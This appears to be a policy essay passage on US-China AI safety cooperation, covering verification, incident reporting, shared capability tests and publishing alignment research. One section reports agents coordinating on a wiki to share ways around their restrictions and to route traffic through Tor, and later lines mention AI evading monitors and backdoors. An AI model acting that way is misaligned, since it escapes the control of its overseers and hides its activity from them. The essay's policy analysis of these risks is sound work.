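|---|---|---|
| One version everywhere | 6 | 12 |
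| A separate European version | 9 | 9 |
| Leave Europe | 20 | 20 |

In the first case, the company applies the European rule worldwide, and Europe's own companies lose little by following it. In the second, it makes a separate version for Europe, and customers elsewhere get no protection. If the European market were worth only 5 points to the company, it would leave Europe in both cases. Meta did something like this in 2024, when it withheld some of its models from the EU and blamed unpredictable regulation.

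How a developer makes a model safer affects how far a rule spreads beyond the country that made it. A developer can easily turn a filter or a label on in one country and off in another. But it would have to train a second model to remove cyberattack material from the training data for European customers alone, so a rule about training data is more likely to protect people elsewhere. Removing the material worldwide might lose the developer some sales, but Moonshot's experience suggests that a modest cut loses few.

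The Brussels effect is weakest for rules that slow AI development. European customers can refuse a model that its developer trained too hastily, but the developer can still use it internally to build the next one. The EU could make slowing that internal work a condition of selling anything in Europe. An ordinary business might accept that condition, but a developer that expected its next system to put it permanently ahead would have much less to fear from losing the European market.

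## Whether safety cooperation can avoid helping a rival

A safety measure that has few drawbacks for a country at home can still help its rival. Suppose American and Chinese scientists design a test of whether an AI model can help someone make a virus. They want to stop terrorists, but each team might learn from the other's questions how to get past a step that had held up its own country's weapons scientists. Cooperation against terrorists would then have made it easier for a hostile state to use a virus as a weapon, and a government that foresees this may refuse to cooperate even on a danger it fears.

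Rival countries work together on sensitive technology. Americans and Russians share the International Space Station, and in 2017 China overtook Britain as the country whose researchers most often wrote AI safety papers with Americans. But some kinds of cooperation give away much more than others.

### Four dangers of working together

In *In Which Areas of Technical AI Safety Could Geopolitical Rivals Cooperate?*, Bucknall, Siddiqui and colleagues (2025) describe four things that could go wrong:

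- **AI advances everywhere.** Research meant to make AI safer can also make it more capable, including in ways that do harm.
- **The rival advances in particular.** A country that is behind may learn more from joint work than the country that is ahead.
- **Sensitive information gets out.** Two countries can hardly study how AI might attack a power grid without discussing the grid's weaknesses.
- **A partner gets an opening to do harm.** It could hide a backdoor in shared software, or use shared computers for something else.

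They then judge how serious each danger is in four areas of technical work. Verification mechanisms are ways to check claims about an AI system, such as how much computing power its developer used to train it. Protocols are written procedures and standards, infrastructure is shared computers and software, and evaluations are tests of what a model can do.

| Area | AI advances everywhere | Rival advances | Information gets out | Opening for harm |
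|---|---|---|---|---|
| Protocols | Minimal | Minimal | Minimal | Minimal |
| Verification mechanisms | Minimal | Minimal | Minimal to moderate | Minimal to moderate |
| Evaluations | Minimal to moderate | Minimal to moderate | Moderate | Minimal to moderate |
| Infrastructure | Minimal to moderate | Minimal to moderate | Moderate | Moderate |

Protocols are best suited to cooperation because the partners mostly write down what both already know, and neither needs access to the other's models. The main remaining problem is that countries sometimes use technical standards to favour their own companies.

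Verification is nearly as safe to cooperate on because it confirms a claim instead of discovering something new. A developer that proves it stayed below a limit on computing power doesn't teach anyone how to build a better model. Evaluations are riskier because testers have to bring out everything a model can do, and the techniques they use also improve models. For example, researchers found that telling a model to "think step by step" made it much better at many tasks, and some developers have since built the instruction into their products. Infrastructure is risky because computers bought for safety research can also train dangerous systems, though a partner who shares the computers has a better chance of noticing such use.

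These ratings are the judgements of Bucknall and colleagues, who assessed the dangers of cooperating but did not try to compare the benefits. A protocol can therefore score well because it does very little, and two governments that chose only the safest subjects might reach an agreement that changed nothing in any laboratory.

### What verification has to reveal

The good rating for verification applies to joint research on the tools. Using them in a rival's data centre is more sensitive, because an inspector who comes to count chips will also see the site's hardware and security measures. The political scientists Andrew Coe and Jane Vaynman argued in *Why Arms Control Is So Rare* (2020) that this problem prevents many agreements, because inspections thorough enough to catch cheating may also show a rival where to strike. This problem could be severe for AI if governments seriously consider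 sabotaging each other's projects.

One solution is to agree in advance on what inspectors can see. Under the Open Skies Treaty, countries flew unarmed aircraft over each other's territory, carrying certified sensors with a fixed resolution. Each government knew how much detail the others would get and could check the aircraft before they took off.

Cryptography may let inspectors see even less. *Cryptographic Data Exchange for Nuclear Warheads* (2025) describes a system for tracking warheads, and its developers showed a prototype to the US State Department in 2023. In this kind of system, a country hands over digitally sealed records that it can't alter afterwards, and later proves particular facts about them without opening them all.

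In a similar scheme for AI, a country might seal 10,000 records of how its data centres used their chips, and an inspector would pick 60 at random for the country to open. If 5% of the records are false, the chance that all 60 are true is 0.95⁶⁰, or about 5%. The inspector would have about a 95% chance of finding at least one false record after reading less than 1% of the records.

This method works only if the inspector can recognise a false record, which may require a tamper-proof device attached to the chips. The method also can't reveal a data centre that the country never declared. Both sides would have to trust the device, and if they developed it together, one side might hide a flaw that let that side fake compliance. Bucknall and colleagues suggest publishing the design and paying outsiders to look for flaws, which would make one harder to hide.

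### Reporting an incident and testing for a virus

A shared procedure for reporting accidents is one of the kinds of cooperation that reveal the least to a rival. Khalid (2026) reports in *U.S.-China AI Security Talks Need Shared Rules Not Grievances* that a swarm of OpenAI's agents turned an abandoned German software wiki into a message board in the spring of 2026. The agents posted about 18,000 times, sharing ways to get around their restrictions and notes on sending traffic through Tor, a network that hides where traffic comes from.

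A useful report to Beijing could include the website's name, a description of the posts and a contact. Chinese officials could then look for similar activity on Chinese websites without knowing how OpenAI had trained the agents. They would still learn from the report that an American company had agents able to coordinate in this way, and if the agents had exploited an unknown software flaw, Washington would probably want to fix it before describing it. But the sender can leave out most of what a rival would like to know.

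RAND's *How Might the United States Engage with China on AI Security* (2025) recommends incident reporting for this reason. It adds that the United States might also learn from the exchange, because all three of China's AI regulations at the time required some form of reporting. The new incident channel between Washington and Beijing would be an obvious place to use a common procedure.

Shared testing for dangerous abilities is one of the two areas that Bucknall and colleagues consider more difficult. But an essay from the Carnegie Endowment (2026), a Washington think tank, recommends that the two countries begin with how to test models for extreme risks. The governments may be starting there too, with the exchange of best practices that Bessent promised in November.

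"Best practices" could mean very different things, however. Consider a test of whether a model can help someone grow a virus:

| What one country shares | What the other could learn |
|---|---|
| When it tests models, and who checks the results | Very little |
| How it compares people working with and without AI | How to run a better experiment |
| The questions and the correct answers | Which steps experts find difficult, and how to do them |
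| The prompts and tools that bring out a model's full ability | How to get more out of its own models |
| Access to the model | What the model can do, and perhaps how to attack it |

The items in the first two rows are close to being protocols, and the two governments could exchange them without much worry. The answers to a biology test could help a weapons programme directly. Hacking tests pose a different problem. RAND points out that a developer can use one to train a model to hack. A computer can check automatically whether the model broke into a practice network, so the developer can let the model try thousands of times and reward each success.

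Countries can also compare results without exchanging tests. Each could write its own secret questions and tell the other only whether a well-known model had passed. Or one country could run its test on the other's model inside a sealed computing environment that kept each side's secrets from the other. Early trials suggest that such environments can at least keep test data private.

The two sides may also have less to hide than they think. According to the Carnegie essay, Anthropic cofounder Jack Clark said the Shanghai AI Lab's tests for extreme risks had given results similar to his company's. If both sides already know that a certain kind of model is dangerous, they reveal little by telling each other.

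### The locks on nuclear weapons

People who want the United States to share AI safety methods with China often cite permissive action links, which are locks that prevent anyone from detonating a nuclear weapon without authorisation. In the early 1960s the United States shared basic designs for these locks with the Soviet Union, because an accidental or rogue Soviet launch would have been a disaster for Americans too. The early locks were also simple enough to explain without revealing anything sensitive about the weapons.

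The United States did not do the same for Pakistan. American officials feared that with better locks, Pakistan would feel able to keep its weapons closer to launch-ready, which could increase the overall risk. The New York Times reported in 2007 that Pakistani officials suspected American technology in their warheads might contain a secret "kill switch". This is the same worry about backdoors that Bucknall and colleagues raise for AI.

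RAND's main lesson is that experts need contact with each other before their countries can cooperate. American and Soviet specialists had dealt with each other before, but a lack of earlier contact hindered cooperation with China and Pakistan, even though other circumstances tended to favour sharing. RAND therefore recommends that American experts meet Chinese experts now, but discuss risk management and reporting rather than technical methods.

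The political scientist Jeffrey Ding studied the same history in *Keep your enemies safer* (2024) and emphasises the technology's complexity. According to *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (2025), he found that sharing more complex safety devices takes close technical cooperation and a lot of trust, because each side risks exposing sensitive information. One country can describe a simple lock and let the other build its own, but a complicated lock may require engineers from both countries to work together.

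The two lessons are hard to reconcile for AI. Methods for controlling advanced AI are likely to be complicated, so by Ding's reasoning the countries would have to work together closely on technical matters, which RAND advises them to avoid. Meetings about reporting procedures might build enough trust for technical work later, but they might also never lead to it.

The concern about Pakistan also applies fairly well to AI. RAND compares safety technology to seatbelts and brakes, which can encourage people to drive faster. Suppose a control method halves the chance that a military AI system fails dangerously. If China responds by using three times as many systems, the expected number of failures rises by half. Sharing the method reduces expected failures only if China uses fewer than twice as many systems as before.

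The comparison is poor in other ways. A lock doesn't make a bomb more powerful, but a method that makes an AI system more reliable also makes it a better product and a better weapon. The United States had a working lock to share, whereas nobody yet has a method that would reliably control an AI system far more capable than its developers. The lock only had to stop unauthorised people, while controls on an AI system may also have to stop the system itself from getting around them. The American government controlled the nuclear designs, but private companies hold most of the knowledge about controlling AI and may not want to give it away.

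### Beijing's line between security and competition

On 30 August 2026, Yuyuan Tantian, a social media account affiliated with the broadcaster CCTV, proposed separating the subjects on which the countries could cooperate from the rest. The post, which also demanded audits of American companies before the September talks, called for a clear distinction between "genuine security threats" and "mere technological competition", according to Bloomberg's *China Rebukes Anthropic, Sets Terms for Key US-China AI Dialogue* (2026). It added that all the participants had to draw the line together.

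The Center for American Progress thought the talks should start from this distinction. It recommended a narrow definition of a security threat that the two governments could widen later. They would probably agree that a model that helps a novice make a pathogen is a threat, but they disagree about much else.

| Subject | Likely American view | Likely Chinese view |
|---|---|---|
| A model that helps novices make pathogens | Security threat | Security threat |
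| Distillation of American models | Security threat | Competition |
| Chinese access to advanced chips | Security threat | Competition |
| Anthropic's Mythos model | An American advantage, and useful for defence | Security threat |

China rejected the American agencies' September accusation of "malicious" distillation (Associated Press, *China Hits Back at US Claims of 'Malicious' AI Distillation*, 2026). Khalid sees distillation as an American grievance, but AI-directed cyberattacks as a problem for both governments. Xiao Qian of Tsinghua University complains that Washington increasingly justifies chip export controls on national security grounds.

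Many Americans don't accept that competition and security are separate. Anthropic's essay *2028*, published in May 2026, argues that the United States and its allies must stay ahead because governments could use powerful AI to repress their citizens and change the balance of power between nations. On that view, anything that helps a Chinese company catch up is a security threat.

Beijing has its own reasons to stretch the definition of national security. The post by Yuyuan Tantian (2026) repeated a Chinese ministry's charge that Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool, could send users' locations and identities to remote servers without their consent. Bloomberg reports that Chinese officials also fear the United States could use Mythos as a weapon against China. The fear has some basis. Khalid cites a June TechCrunch report that the National Security Agency was preparing the model for offensive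 cyber operations. Yet Xi warned in July against "overstretching the national security concept", according to a September column in Jewish World Review.

If the two governments decided jointly what counts as a threat, each would have a veto, so the list would probably be short. They could include only what both would forbid their own developers to do. For example, both might stop a developer from publishing a model that helped novices make pathogens. The list would leave out American companies' efforts to gain a lead and Chinese companies' efforts to catch up, because neither government would stop its own companies. It would also leave out hacking by the governments' own agencies, although each side fears the other's.

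### Publishing alignment research

Alignment research, the work on making AI systems do what their developers intend, seems to be something rival countries can share. The Center for American Progress wants both governments to declare that the latest work on alignment and control should be public. It argues that a better control technique gives no country a lasting advantage, and that keeping such a technique secret makes others more likely to lose control of a model.

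It also suggests that the United States might gain by publishing even if China did not. Chinese developers could use the American methods, and because they release many of their models openly, the improvements might spread to users everywhere. Blomquist and colleagues likewise note that a country with enough money and enough to lose may find it worthwhile to provide a public good even if no one else contributes.

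Cooperating on safety without helping a rival is difficult because work on safety often makes AI more capable as well, which Blomquist and colleagues call "safety-capability entanglement". A well-known example is reinforcement learning from human feedback, in which people rate a model's answers and training makes the well-rated kind more common. This helps developers discourage harmful answers and also makes chatbots more useful. RAND points out that the same method would work equally well for teaching a model Communist Party ideology. A method that gives developers better control over a model can therefore also help a government that wants to use AI for repression or war.

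RAND's other example is interpretability, the study of what happens inside a model. Researchers hope to use it to check that a system is safe, but in a few cases their discoveries have inspired more efficient designs. These designs are especially valuable to developers who can't get enough chips, such as those in China.

Whether the United States should publish a method depends on how these effects compare. Suppose Washington counts an accident in a Chinese laboratory as a loss of 1,000 points, and publishing the method would cut the chance of one from 2% to 1%. That reduction is worth 10 points. If publishing also improved Chinese models by an amount that Washington counted as a loss of 4 points, the net gain would be 6. But if Chinese developers responded to safer models by taking more risks, the chance of an accident might fall only to 1.8%. Publishing would then prevent an expected loss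 of 2 points and cause a loss of 4, so Washington would keep the method secret.

Some people reply that Chinese researchers would soon discover the same things anyway. RAND accepts that this is partly true, but thinks that even a few months could matter if AI progress speeds up. The reply also weakens the case for publishing. If China would find the method by itself in three months, the United States gives away only three months' advantage by publishing it, but also prevents only three months' worth of accidents.

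Different kinds of alignment research may need different treatment. If a developer published an account of how an AI system evaded its monitoring software, developers everywhere could use it to fix their monitors. The account wouldn't make their models any more capable, though it might give attackers ideas. Bucknall and colleagues similarly think that countries could jointly test systems for supervising AI without the risks of jointly testing the models themselves. New training methods are the hardest case, because a model that follows its developer's intentions more closely is also a better product. If such methods turn out to be the only way to keep very capable systems under control, a government that published all its other alignment research would still be withholding what its rival most needed.
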